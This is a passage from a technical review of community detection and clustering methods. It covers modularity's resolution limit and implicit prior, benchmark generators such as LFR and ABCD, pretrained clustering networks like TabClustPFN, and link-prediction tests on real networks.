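Among the pairs with a given modularity, arrangements with equal-sized, equally dense groups vastly outnumber the rest in a large network, so the implicit model generates almost nothing else. With $B$ such groups and $E$ links, of which $E_{\text{in}}$ lie inside groups, the modularity is

$$Q = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E} - \frac{\gamma}{B}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the resolution parameter, which sets how heavily links expected by chance count. In standard modularity it is 1.

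The model can't generate every combination of $B$ and $E_{\text{in}}$. Because $\beta$ controls both, it can't generate many weakly connected groups. Even when $\gamma$ also varies, many combinations remain impossible, and in large networks the groups are nearly always much stronger than the Kesten–Stigum threshold requires. Such groups are easy to find, and many other methods would probably find them just as well.

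For ten million nodes with a mean degree of 10, Peixoto and Kirkley find that the implied prior on the number of groups has two peaks, one at a small number of groups and another close to the number of nodes. As $\beta$ increases, nearly all the probability jumps from the higher number of groups to the lower one. The peak near the number of nodes exists because almost any partition gives a modularity close to zero, and most partitions of a large network have a very large number of groups. High modularity requires links to fall mostly within groups, which happens in far fewer networks.

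Strict maximisation, which returns only the top-scoring partition, corresponds to letting $\beta$ grow without limit. The model then concentrates on networks with a modularity close to 1. With no links between the $B$ groups, the modularity is $1 - 1/B$, so the highest-scoring networks have as many separate groups as their links allow. With a mean degree of 10, a network of ten million nodes would have roughly 900,000 groups of about 11 nodes, all linked to one another within each group. Peixoto and Kirkley use this prior to explain why maximising modularity finds groups even in random networks.

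### The resolution limit

A method with such a prior might be expected to report too many groups, but modularity can also report too few. In 2007, Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that it merges obvious groups if the network is large enough. Take a ring of $B$ equal groups, each joined to the next by a single link, with $E$ links in total. If every group is separate, $B$ links run between groups and the share of links expected inside them is $1/B$. Merging neighbours in pairs halves the number of groups and the number of links between them:

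$$Q_{\text{separate}} = 1 - \frac{B}{E} - \frac{1}{B}, \qquad Q_{\text{pairs}} = 1 - \frac{B}{2E} - \frac{2}{B}$$

The difference is

$$Q_{\text{pairs}} - Q_{\text{separate}} = \frac{B}{2E} - \frac{1}{B}$$

This is positive when $B^2 > 2E$, so merging raises modularity once the number of groups exceeds $\sqrt{2E}$.

Suppose each group in the ring has five nodes, all linked to one another. With 20 groups, modularity is higher when the groups are kept separate than when adjacent pairs are merged, and with 22 the two partitions tie. For 24 groups, Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, give scores of 0.8674 for the separate groups and 0.8712 for the merged pairs. Adding similar groups elsewhere on the ring therefore changes the best partition of the groups already there, so modularity lacks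 the locality that Ackerman describes.

The problem also occurs in networks other than rings. Merging any two groups raises modularity if the number of links between them exceeds the number expected by chance, $d_1 d_2/(2E)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the groups' total degrees. In a large network, this expected number can be far below 1 for two small groups, so even one link between them exceeds it. *Community detection in graphs* (Fortunato, 2009) gives the general rule that two linked groups merge if the total degree of each is below about $\sqrt{2E}$. Groups with more links between them can merge at larger sizes. In the most extreme case that Fortunato and Barthélemy consider, the limit is a quarter of the network's links.

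Peixoto and Kirkley tested networks with 10,000 nodes and a mean degree of 5, which have 25,000 links. The limit is $\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 224 groups. They planted 587 groups at random, not in a ring, each with about 17 nodes and a total degree of about 85. Two such groups are expected to share only 0.15 links by chance. Maximising standard modularity merged many of the groups.

### Choosing the resolution parameter

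Raising $\gamma$ reduces the modularity gained by merging groups. On the ring, the limit becomes $\sqrt{2\gamma E}$ groups, so a large enough $\gamma$ separates any number of groups. But a large $\gamma$ can also break up genuine large groups, and modularity can't be used to choose $\gamma$, because scores for different values aren't comparable.

Newman (2016), in *Modularity optimization and maximum likelihood are equivalent*, derived the right value for one model. In this model, the expected number of links between two nodes is $\omega_{\text{in}}$ times the number expected by chance if they are in the same group, and $\omega_{\text{out}}$ times that number if they aren't. Moving a pair of nodes into the same group therefore adds $\ln(\omega_{\text{in}}/\omega_{\text{out}})$ to the log-likelihood for each link between them and subtracts $\omega_{\text{in}} - \omega_{\text{out}}$ for each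 link expected by chance. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\omega_{\text{in}} - \omega_{\text{out}}}{\ln \omega_{\text{in}} - \ln \omega_{\text{out}}}$$

With this $\gamma$, maximising modularity and maximising the likelihood give the same partition. If 90% of the links lie inside groups, the formula gives 0.73 for two equal groups, 2.0 for ten, and about 62 for the networks with 587 groups. Newman estimated $\gamma$ for several real networks by alternately finding groups and updating the link rates. His estimates ranged from 0.59 for a network of dolphins to 3.63 for a network of emails, so the usual value of 1 is rarely right. *Relating modularity maximization and stochastic block models in multilayer networks* (2018) extends the equivalence to networks with several kinds of link.

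Newman had already identified the assumption that all groups are statistically similar, and noted that the method implicitly favours groups of equal size. But the equivalence takes the two link rates as known and has no prior on the number of groups, so it doesn't provide a description length. Peixoto and Kirkley's model generates the number of groups, the partition and the strength of the groups as well as the network, so they can run the maximisation for many values of $\gamma$ and keep the result with the shortest description.

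On their planted networks, this removes both errors. With $\gamma = 1$, maximising modularity finds spurious groups when there are few real ones and too few groups when there are more than 224. The value of $\gamma$ with the shortest description gives close to the planted number across the whole range, including 587 groups. "Number" here means an effective number that gives little weight to tiny groups. Two groups with 49.5% of the nodes each and ten with 0.1% each have an effective number of about 2.1. The actual number is often too high, because tiny groups barely change the modularity and so barely change the description length. (The Dirichlet process mixture has a similar problem with small extra groups.)

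A single $\gamma$ also imposes one typical group size on the whole network, so networks with both large and small groups remain difficult. Peixoto and Kirkley prefer the nested stochastic block model, which has explicit priors and puts groups inside larger groups. On the same planted networks, it recovered both the actual and the effective number of groups.

Another option is to change the score. The constant Potts model compares the links in a group with a fixed density instead of the number expected by chance. On the ring of five-node groups, merging two neighbours adds one link and 25 pairs of nodes, so a density above 1/25 keeps them separate however long the ring is. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that this model has no resolution limit under one formal definition. It also points out that always returning each connected part of the network as a group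 meets the same definition, although this would put the entire ring in one group. With the constant Potts model, the user still has to choose the density.

### Whether users are committed to the implied model

Peixoto (2024) argues in *Hidden models and latent compression in community detection* that people who maximise modularity can't consistently reject its implicit model if they interpret the groups as evidence of how the links formed, for example by saying that people in the same group tend to befriend one another. The argument applies even if they have never thought about how their network arose.

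This is right about the posterior but too strong about the rest of the model. Someone who treats the highest-scoring partition as the most probable one has to do so for every network, including those where that partition merges 587 groups. But the two-peaked prior also depends on $f(A)$ and on the use of maximum entropy. A user could hold a different view of which networks are common, expect only a few groups, and still get the same partition from each network. That user would have to state this view before anyone could calculate a description length from it, and could no longer describe the method as free of assumptions about the data.

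A purely descriptive use doesn't carry the same commitment. Peixoto and Kirkley give the example of Infomap, a method that looks for groups where a random walker on the network tends to stay for a long time. In a sparse random network, a walker may get trapped in places that are better connected by chance. If the aim is to find those places, reporting them isn't a mistake, even though every link had the same probability. The same applies to k-means, which engineers first used to compress signals by replacing each value with the nearest of a few standard values. The k-means objective is then the squared error of the compressed signal, which the engineer wants to be low whether or not the signal contains Gaussian groups. Raykov and colleagues note that most studies looking for subtypes of parkinsonism also use k-means. A physician who concludes from such a study that there are three subtypes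 is making a claim about patients, and needs a reason to think that the subtypes are similar enough in size and spread, or far enough apart, for k-means to find them.

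## Experiments on data with known groups

In an experiment on artificial data, the researcher hides the planted partition from the method, scores how much of it the method recovers, and averages the scores over many random data sets.

Girvan and Newman designed a test that was long the standard for community detection. Each network has 128 nodes in four groups of 32, and each node has about 16 links. The experimenter sets how many of these lead outside the node's own group. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2009), in *Community detection algorithms*, ran a dozen methods on these networks. Most did well when few links led outside, but all began to fail well before that number reached 12, the value expected if links were placed at random. These failures are only partly due to the methods, because for large networks with four groups and a mean degree of 16, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is already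 at 9 outside links. A low score can therefore result from too little information in the network rather than from a bad prior.

### Groups in random data

The simplest test uses data with no groups. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) studies random networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a link probability of 2%, there is typically a partition into seven groups with about 36 links inside each, compared with 8 in a random partition. Its modularity is about 0.49, higher than the 0.36 for the two joined triangles. There are around 10<sup>165</sup> ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups, so some of them have far more internal links than average, and maximising modularity selects one of these.

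The problem persists in larger random networks. As nodes are added at the same mean degree, the highest modularity approaches a value that depends only on that degree, about 0.63 for a mean degree of 4. Networks with no randomness can have even higher modularity. If 10,000 nodes form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, cutting the ring into 100 equal arcs gives a modularity of 0.98, although every position on the ring is equivalent. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of random networks.

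Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested methods on random networks of 1,000 nodes. The methods that maximise modularity always reported a few groups, even when each node had many links. Infomap put all the nodes in one group unless the mean degree was low.

k-means always returns the number of groups the user asks for, so it will obviously divide a single Gaussian cloud if k is 2 or more. The more serious problem is that the pieces can then pass a statistical test. Suppose we draw 100 points from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and k-means cuts them in half near the middle. The means of the two halves are about 1.6 apart. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, that would be eight standard errors, so an ordinary test reports a highly significant difference between two halves of the same population.

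Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, generated 2,000 data sets of 100 points, each from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, and used k-means to split each set into three groups. An ordinary test for a difference between groups gave far too many small p-values. Using separate points for the test didn't fix this. In the one-dimensional example, if a researcher used half of the points to place the cut and the other half to test it, the test points on either side of the cut would still have means about 1.6 apart. In simulations by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, an ordinary test gave false positives in 85% to 100% of cases.

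Both papers correct the test by comparing the observed difference only with differences in data sets that the clustering method divides into the same groups. The corrected tests still assume that measurements have a Gaussian distribution around their means.

### Rings inside rings

An experimenter can also generate data with groups that violate a method's known assumptions. In tests by Raykov and colleagues, k-means did badly on groups with unequal widths, unequal sizes or elongated shapes. It can still find such groups if they are far enough apart, but it can't separate concentric rings, however wide the gap between them.

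In a simple example, half the points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other half around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both rings have their mean at the centre, so the k-means objective for the correct partition is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5 per point, the same as for a single group and the highest value any partition can have. Cutting both rings in half with a straight line through the centre lowers the objective to 3.4 per point. K-means therefore ranks this partition above the correct one, even though the two have zero mutual information. Making the outer ring larger does not change this ranking.

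Single linkage separates the two rings if the points along each ring are closer together than the rings are to each other. On two overlapping Gaussian groups, it would usually do much worse than k-means. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could recommend either method, depending on which test it was.

### The LFR benchmark

Girvan and Newman's networks suit modularity because modularity's implicit model also has groups of equal size and density. Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi introduced a harder test, now called the LFR benchmark after their initials, in *Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms* (2008). Its node degrees and group sizes follow power laws, so a few nodes have very many links and a few groups are very large. The mixing parameter $\mu$ is the share of a node's links that lead outside its group. The generator draws the degrees and group sizes,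 places each node in a group big enough to hold its internal links, and rewires links until each node's share of outside links is close to $\mu$.

On Girvan and Newman's networks, maximising modularity recovered the planted groups perfectly when up to 6 of each node's 16 links led outside its group. On LFR networks of 1,000 nodes, it began to fail even when the groups were only loosely connected to one another, and it did worse with 5,000 nodes. Lancichinetti and colleagues found that the planted partition had lower modularity than the partition the method returned, which had merged small groups, so a better search for the maximum couldn't have helped.

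Lancichinetti and Fortunato found the opposite problem with Newman and Leicht's mixture model for networks. Starting the fitting procedure from the planted partition gave a much more accurate answer, with a higher likelihood, than starting from a random one. The likelihood therefore ranked the two answers correctly, but the search from a random start had missed the better one. This check is impossible on real data because it requires knowing the correct partition.

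The accuracy of a score can also depend on how it is maximized. Louvain, a fast procedure for raising modularity, moves single nodes between groups, then merges each group into one node and repeats. It did better on LFR networks than a slower, more thorough search for maximum modularity. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suggest that this is probably because Louvain stops short of the true maximum. Louvain's accuracy fell on networks of 50,000 and 100,000 nodes, while Infomap's held up, and they ranked Infomap best overall.

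### Two methods on each other's ideal data

Peixoto and Kirkley tested modularity and the nested stochastic block model on networks drawn from each method's own model.

The nested model addresses a weakness of the ordinary stochastic block model, which needs a link count for each group and each pair of groups, or 5,050 counts for 100 groups. *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (Vu-Le, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the usual prior, the information needed to describe these counts penalises large numbers of groups, so the model can't detect more than roughly $\sqrt{N}$ groups in a network of $N$ nodes.

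The nested model treats each group as a node in a smaller network, with the link counts as its links. It then groups those nodes and repeats the process until one group is left. Each level acts as a prior for the counts on the level below, so a regular pattern of counts takes few bits to describe. The prior doesn't require groups to have equal sizes or to link mostly within themselves.

Peixoto and Kirkley measured accuracy as the share of nodes placed in the correct group, after matching the groups' labels as well as possible. They also calculated how much longer, on average, a network's description is under the model that didn't generate it.

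| Networks drawn from | Accuracy of modularity | Accuracy of the nested model | Extra description length under the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity's implicit model | Perfect | Perfect | Grows like $\log N$ |
| The nested model | Tends to zero as $N$ grows | Much better, but not perfect | Grows like $N \log N$ |

Going from a thousand nodes to a million doubles $\log N$ but multiplies $N \log N$ by 2,000. The full description of a network also tends to grow like $N \log N$. As networks grow, the share of the message that the nested model wastes on modularity's networks therefore shrinks toward zero, while the share that modularity's model wastes on the nested model's networks does not. Peixoto and Kirkley had to use bounds for these lengths, but the bounds can only understate the asymmetry.

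The perfect scores in the first row are for settings where modularity's model does generate groups. Two methods with quite different priors both find these strong groups, so finding them is little evidence for either prior.

The first row also shows that a flexible prior can perform almost as well as one that assumes the right structure. The nested model treats equal, dense groups as one possibility among many, and its results are barely worse when they occur. The same effect appears in Peixoto's mixture of $M$ models, where adding candidates lengthens the description by only a few bits.

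The second row is weaker evidence for the nested model than it may seem, because the networks were drawn from that model and the nested method was bound to do well on them if its search worked. The result measures how much worse modularity does when groups are unequal or link mostly to nodes outside them, but not how often real networks have such groups.

### The generator is a prior too

Whoever writes a benchmark decides which problems occur and how often. The resulting ranking of methods therefore applies to that mix of problems, and McCarthy and colleagues note that users have to hope the benchmark resembles the networks they will analyse.

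The LFR benchmark was a clear improvement on networks with four equal groups, but Lancichinetti and Fortunato describe it as a special case of the planted partition model. They acknowledge that it has very few triangles, whereas in real social networks two friends of the same person often know each other. It also has no groups within groups, so Yang, Perotti and Tessone (2017), in *Hierarchical benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms*, built a version with them. The planted groups themselves are sometimes doubtful. *Improved Community Detection using Stochastic Block Models* (2025) mentions two LFR networks, generated with parameters from real data, that an earlier study had left out. A large proportion of the planted groups in these networks were internally disconnected.

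Many researchers now use ABCD, a generator similar to LFR that is faster and gives better control over mixing. *Recursive Neighbor Pruning* (2026) uses ABCD as its main test because its groups, unlike those of LFR, stay well connected as mixing increases.

Aref and Mathiyarasan (2025), in *Robust Markov stability for community detection*, compared 30 methods on 500 ABCD networks with up to 1,000 nodes and five levels of mixing. No method performed best at every level. Methods based on modularity or random walks generally did better than those that infer a block model. This may not contradict the two-way test, because the comparison didn't include the nested model, and the planted groups in ABCD networks have more internal links than expected by chance, which is what modularity measures. Every network also had planted groups, so the comparison didn't penalize methods that tend to report groups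 in random data.

The rankings also depended on the score. Leiden, a successor to Louvain that guarantees connected groups, was among the top seven methods at every level of mixing by adjusted mutual information, but ranked lower on another measure of similarity. The only other method always in the top seven was Aref and Mathiyarasan's own, PyGenStabilityOne. It chooses how finely to divide a network using a model trained on 10,000 other ABCD networks with known groups. They say the method needs no assumptions from the user, but it takes assumptions from its training networks, and these matched the test data unusually well.

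In other recent tests, different methods did best. *Community detection in small-sample ordinal regimes* (2026) used simulated data with three planted groups. Infomap had the highest adjusted Rand index, 0.839, but found four groups, while Leiden scored 0.794 and found the correct three. The choice between them might therefore depend on whether someone needs to know how many groups there are or which items belong together. *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks* (2025) reports that when there were many planted groups, Louvain and a block model usually found too few and Infomap tended to find too many.

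Vu-Le and colleagues show most directly how the generator affects the result. Their generator, EC-SBM, takes a real network and a partition of it, then produces an artificial network with the same number and sizes of groups and similar links. They applied it to 74 real networks, each partitioned by four clustering methods, which gave 296 artificial networks. They then tested whether block models become more accurate if one splits every reported group that can be cut in two by removing only a few links.

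Splitting made the block models more accurate when the planted groups came from the constant Potts model at a fine resolution, but less accurate overall when they came from modularity. The fine-resolution partitions typically had about 51 times as many groups as a flat block model finds in the same real network, while the modularity partitions had about 0.8 times as many. Splitting therefore helped where the block models had merged many small, dense groups, and reduced accuracy where the planted groups were large and sparse.

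On the same EC-SBM networks, flat block models were generally more accurate than nested ones without splitting, but the nested models were more accurate with splitting. These networks come from neither model exactly, so the guarantee that a flexible prior does little harm doesn't apply to them.

Generating more realistic networks still requires deciding which features of real networks they have to match. *Generating Synthetic Citation Networks with Communities* (2026) scores generators on how closely their output resembles real citation networks. Some of its measures favor generators that reproduce the group statistics they were given. Without those measures, LFR and all the block models did worse, and the top three generators were ones that don't explicitly plant groups.

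## Experiments that set the prior by training

A benchmark generator can also supply training data. An experimenter can draw millions of artificial data sets with known groups and train a neural network to recover those groups. Changing the generator then changes the network's prior while the rest of the method stays the same.

### Learning to cluster from labelled problems

The idea of learning to cluster from other problems is older than these networks. Garg and Kalai, in *Meta-Unsupervised-Learning* (2016), and *Supervising Unsupervised Learning* (2017), treat a whole data set with its correct partition as one training example. They assume that past and future problems are independent draws from the same distribution. A researcher can then run $M$ clustering methods on $n$ past problems and keep the one with the lowest average error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected error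 on a new problem exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}$$

The error is one minus the Rand index. With ten methods and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.21 for 250 problems and 0.03 for 10,000. It only compares the chosen method with the other candidates, which could all be bad.

One experiment used 250 two-class data sets from OpenML, a public repository. The candidates were five clustering methods, each run with and without standardising the variables. A regression used a few properties of the data and of the resulting partition to predict how well each candidate would do. With enough training problems, choosing by this prediction gave a higher average adjusted Rand index than always using any one candidate. Past problems were thus useful for deciding whether to standardise, which can't be decided from the data alone.

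Garg and Kalai also offer a way around Kleinberg's theorem. Single linkage with a maximum link length $r$ violates only one of the theorem's conditions, scale invariance, so they set $r$ to the shortest distance between items in different groups across all past problems. If every problem, old and new, switches from metres to centimetres, $r$ changes too and the partition stays the same. Changing the units of the new problem alone can change its partition, so the method works only if the old problems share a scale with the new one.

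### Training on artificial problems

Labelled collections are small, but a generator can produce any number of problems. Müller and colleagues used this in 2021 to introduce prior-data fitted networks for supervised learning. The version for clustering works as follows:

1. The experimenter writes a generator that draws a number of groups, their sizes and shapes, and then the items.
2. A transformer, a type of neural network that can compare all the rows of a table with one another, receives the items without their groups and returns a probability for each possible group.
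3. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct groups more probable, then repeats this with new artificial data sets.
4. The experimenter freezes the parameters and applies the network to real data.

Training minimises the average of $-\log_2 q(b|X)$, where $q(b|X)$ is the probability that the network gives to the planted partition $b$ of a data set $X$. Each term in this average is the number of bits needed to send the partition to someone who already has the items and the network. If 70% of the artificial data sets almost identical to $X$ have two groups and 30% have three, the average is lowest when the network gives two groups a probability of 0.7 and three groups a probability of 0.3. A perfectly trained network would therefore return the posterior over partitions under the generator.

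The training set $d$ is no longer empty. However, the experimenter generated every pair in it, so it contains no information about real problems beyond what went into the generator.

### Cluster-PFN and ZEUS

In *Transformers can do Bayesian Clustering*, Bhaskaran and Viering (2025) trained a network called Cluster-PFN on Gaussian mixtures with up to five features. The numbering of groups is arbitrary, so they numbered the groups by distance from the origin to give the network a consistent target. Some of the generated data sets have only one group, so the network can predict a single group when given new data.

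On 1,000 new two-dimensional data sets from the easier of two generators, Cluster-PFN found the right number of groups in 64% of cases. Variational inference, a standard approximation to the posterior, found it in 54% with 100 random starts and took about 5,000 times as long. However, the competing methods could not choose fewer than two groups, so they would get any data set with one group wrong.

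The results on four real genomic data sets were weaker. With few or no missing values, Cluster-PFN did worse than the competing methods on three of the four. A version trained on data with many missing values did better than the standard version even on complete data, and beat all the competitors once about 30% of the values were missing. Bhaskaran and Viering suggest that some of the real data don't fit the Gaussian prior. But variational inference used the same prior, so a poor fit to the prior can't fully explain why the network did worse. The network may also approximate the posterior badly for data unlike any in its training.

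*ZEUS* (Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to give each item new coordinates, then uses k-means to divide the items into as many groups as the user specifies. Training pulls each group into a compact, round cluster, so the network learns to turn data into a form that suits k-means. For each training data set, the generator draws two to ten well-separated Gaussian groups. In half of the data sets, it then applies a random invertible transformation, which bends the groups without merging them. It also adds categorical columns to some data sets.

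| Average rank among eight methods (lower is better) | ZEUS | k-means on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 artificial data sets, warped | 2.15 | 4.45 |
| 20 artificial data sets, not warped | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| 34 real data sets | 3.60 | 3.90 |

ZEUS has a large advantage on warped data from its own generator but only a small one on real data. The real data sets were also selected favourably, since Marszałek and colleagues kept only those on which at least one method reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.4.

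The ZEUS paper also compares versions of the model trained with different objectives. The version that scored highest on artificial data (0.91 on unwarped data and 0.89 on warped data) scored only 0.49 on real data. The version the researchers adopted scored slightly lower on artificial data (0.89 and 0.86) but 0.57 on real data. They interpret this mismatch as a sign that the generator may not match some real data. Without labelled real data, an experimenter would have chosen the version that performs worse on real data.

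### TabClustPFN

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TabClustPFN*, trained a network on about five million artificial data sets with a broader generator:

| Property | Setting |
|---|---|
| Items | 500 to 1,000 |
| Features | 2 to 64 |
| Number of groups | 2 with probability 0.3, otherwise 3 to 10 with equal probability |
| Type of data | 40% Gaussian mixtures, 60% from a generator based on that of ZEUS |

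The ZEUS-type generator warps only half of its data sets, so about 30% of the total are warped.

These settings build some strong assumptions into the prior. Because the generator never produces data with only one group, the network cannot output a single group and will divide even a single Gaussian cloud. In the Gaussian mixtures, every group has at least 10% of the items, so if there are ten groups, they must all be the same size. Two groups may overlap by up to 80% with two features but only by up to about 5% with 64, where overlap is the sum of their two misclassification rates. The Gaussian part of the prior therefore assumes that data with many features have clear groups.

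TabClustPFN has two parts. The first returns a partition for each number of groups from two to ten. It is trained to maximise a smooth version of the adjusted Rand index, which doesn't depend on how the groups are numbered. It therefore learns to return partitions that score well on average over data from the generator, and these needn't match the posterior probabilities. The second part estimates the number of groups. Zhao and colleagues formed sets of answers that should contain the true number 95% of the time, and the sets contained it 96.8% of the time. For data with one group, the sets would never contain the true number, because TabClustPFN considers only two to ten groups.

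On 49 new artificial data sets, 25 from the Gaussian generator and 24 from the ZEUS-type generator, the network had a median rank of 2 among 18 methods that set the number of groups automatically. k-means had a median rank of 5 when the number was set using the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups.

On 44 real data sets, TabClustPFN again had the best rank among methods that choose the number of groups. But its advantage was not statistically significant over two much older methods, k-means and agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups.

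| Median adjusted Rand index on real data | Easier data sets | Harder data sets |
|---|---|---|
| TabClustPFN | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| k-means with silhouette | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Agglomerative clustering with silhouette | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Zhao and colleagues classed a data set as easier if the best method scored at least 0.4 on it, and as harder if the best score was between 0.1 and 0.4. They dropped data sets on which every method scored below 0.1, but would have kept one on which only the new network did well. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the learned prior fails completely.

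The benchmark also has its own distribution over the number of groups. Of the 44 real data sets, 26 have two classes, about twice the share of two-class data sets in the generator. Always predicting two groups would give a median error of zero, while TabClustPFN's median error was about one.

### Changing the generator

Zhao and colleagues also trained the same network on each part of the generator separately. These are the median adjusted Rand indices:

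| Training data | Gaussian test data | ZEUS-type test data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ZEUS-type only | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

This ablation is the most direct evidence that the prior matters, because it changes only the training data. That change raises the score on real data from 0.23 to 0.39, whereas changing the network's decoder or training objective moved it by only about 0.04. The network trained on both types of data did as well on each type as the network trained on that type alone, which fits Peixoto's argument that adding models to a mixture does little harm. The ablation doesn't show which feature of the ZEUS-type data helped, since those data include both categorical columns and warped groups.

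Several other generators didn't help. One used random causal models, which work well for supervised networks, and formed groups by dividing a numerical output into ranges. It performed poorly, and the groups often couldn't be recovered from the features. Another passed Gaussian groups through unrestricted random neural networks, which can map different groups onto the same region. Training with two other kinds of transformation went smoothly but didn't improve the results.

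A generator for clustering therefore seems to need groups that are detectable in the features, but real classes aren't always detectable. If doctors define high blood pressure by a cutoff, the data may have no gap or change in density there, much as in the causal models that failed. Leaving such problems out of the generator amounts to deciding that they aren't clustering problems.

The network's starting parameters also affect the result. In a smaller experiment with 16,000 training data sets, a network that started from random parameters reached a median adjusted Rand index of 0.42. The same network reached 0.63 when part of it started from a model already trained for supervised prediction. When training is limited, the data used to train the earlier model are therefore also part of the prior.

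### Networks with node attributes

*Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to networks whose nodes have attributes, such as the words in a scientific paper. Its generator draws groups first, then uses them to produce the attributes and the links. Nodes' tendency to link within their group varies from weak to strong. After training on 80,000 artificial networks, the model gives each node of a real network new coordinates, which k-means clusters.

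On ten real networks, the model had an average normalized mutual information of 0.395, compared with 0.385 for the best of 16 other methods, most of which need separate training or fitting for each network. Its scores varied widely between networks. On a network from Reddit, it scored 0.86, the highest of any method. On the social network Pokec, it scored 0.11, while the method with the second-best average scored 0.38. Liu and colleagues suggest that attributes and links are related differently in Pokec than in typical cases from their generator.

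The breadth of the generator mattered less here than for TabClustPFN. Training only on networks whose links are mostly inside groups lowered the average from 0.395 to 0.386. Removing a step that scales every node's coordinates to the same length lowered it to 0.344. The trained model's inductive bias therefore comes from its architecture as well as its training data.

They also prove that some generator of this kind, combined with a suitable encoder, can approximate real networks as closely as one likes, but they don't prove that their own generator can. The proof assumes that the correct groups helped produce both the attributes and the links. Peixoto needs the same kind of assumption to reject the uniform average.

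### Whether past problems can supply the prior

These systems suggest that a network can learn a good prior from many earlier problems, so nobody needs to choose one for each new data set. Garg and Kalai go further and argue that their approach avoids the subjectivity of unsupervised learning and makes clustering well defined.

One objection is that the assumption has moved into the collection of problems. By Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument, someone still has to judge that the new problem resembles the old ones. OpenML includes its classification data sets because people wanted to predict their labels, and they are not a random sample of the data that people cluster. Class labels are also a doubtful measure of clustering quality, since a data set can have several useful partitions.

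The reply is stronger against artificial generators than against collections of real problems. A real collection can reveal regularities that nobody wrote down, such as how often standardising helps. A network trained only on artificial data can at best compute what its generator implies. Real problems influence such a network when experimenters compare generators and keep one that does well on labelled data.

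In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar assumption in supervised networks. Unlabelled rows can improve predictions only if the prior links the distribution of the features to the rule that produces the labels. When they trained a network to use unlabelled rows, its accuracy on real data sets with 16 to 96 labelled rows rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. But they prove that if the true problem lies outside the prior, this link can make the predictions arbitrarily worse than the best the prior allows, even with unlimited labelled data. A clustering network has no labelled rows, so it depends entirely on this link.

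Labelled items from the new data set can help where the prior falls short. In *Clustering by Attention*, Shokry and Khalafallah (2025) applied a pretrained network to artificial data sets of 2,000 points. The network separated the easy groups without labels but needed some for complex shapes, so they gave it 100 labelled points. It was more accurate than k-means on those shapes, but the labels made the task partly supervised, so this isn't a fair comparison of priors.

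To show that a learned prior works across fields, researchers would have to test it on fields left out of training. They could train a network on problems from every field but one, such as ecology, fix the network and its settings, test it on the omitted field, and repeat this for each field. They would need evidence for the correct partitions other than the clustered features, such as breeding experiments for species. The tests would have to include data with no groups and keep the data sets on which every method fails. They should also include an untrained network, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) does when comparing generators for supervised prediction, to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. The learned prior would pass if it beat k-means and other simple methods in most of the omitted fields, and if its lead grew as more fields were added to the training set.

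The closest existing test is an early one by Garg and Kalai, who trained a network on pairs of items from many small OpenML data sets to predict whether both items belonged to the same class. On data sets not used in training, the network was more accurate than always guessing the more common answer for each data set. But they held out individual data sets instead of whole fields, and didn't compare the network with a clustering method.

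## Tests on real networks by prediction and compression

A real network comes with no correct partition to compare a method's answer with, so researchers use its links instead. They can hide some of the links and measure how well the method's groups predict them. They can also measure how briefly the whole network can be described using the groups.

### Predicting hidden links

In a link prediction test, the researcher removes a random share of the links, runs the method on the rest, and uses the resulting groups to score every unlinked pair of nodes, including those whose links were removed. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random removed link scores higher than a random pair that never had a link, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

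Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, add a second test called link description, in which the scores must separate the links the method was given from the pairs that appeared unlinked. They argue that no method can be perfect at both tests, because groups that reproduce the observed network exactly treat the hidden links as absent.

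Take the two joined triangles and hide one link inside a triangle. Several block-model methods score a pair by counting the observed links between its two groups, adding 1, and dividing by the number of possible links plus 2. That gives these AUCs:

| Groups | Link prediction | Link description |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The two triangles | 1 | 0.89 |
| Every node alone | 0.5 | 1 |

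With the triangles as groups, the hidden link scores 0.6 and the eight true non-links score 0.18. With every node in its own group, the groups reproduce the observed links perfectly, but the hidden link scores the same as the true non-links. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore treat good description with poor prediction as a sign of overfitting, which usually means too many groups. Poor results on both suggest underfitting, and good prediction with poor description suggests a good fit.

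### Sixteen methods on 572 networks

They applied 16 methods to 572 networks, of which 34% were biological, 22% social, 21% economic, 12% technological, 7% transport and 4% information networks. On the same network, some methods found ten times as many groups as others. Modularity, Infomap and two methods based on statistical tests typically found two to three times as many groups as the block models and spectral methods.

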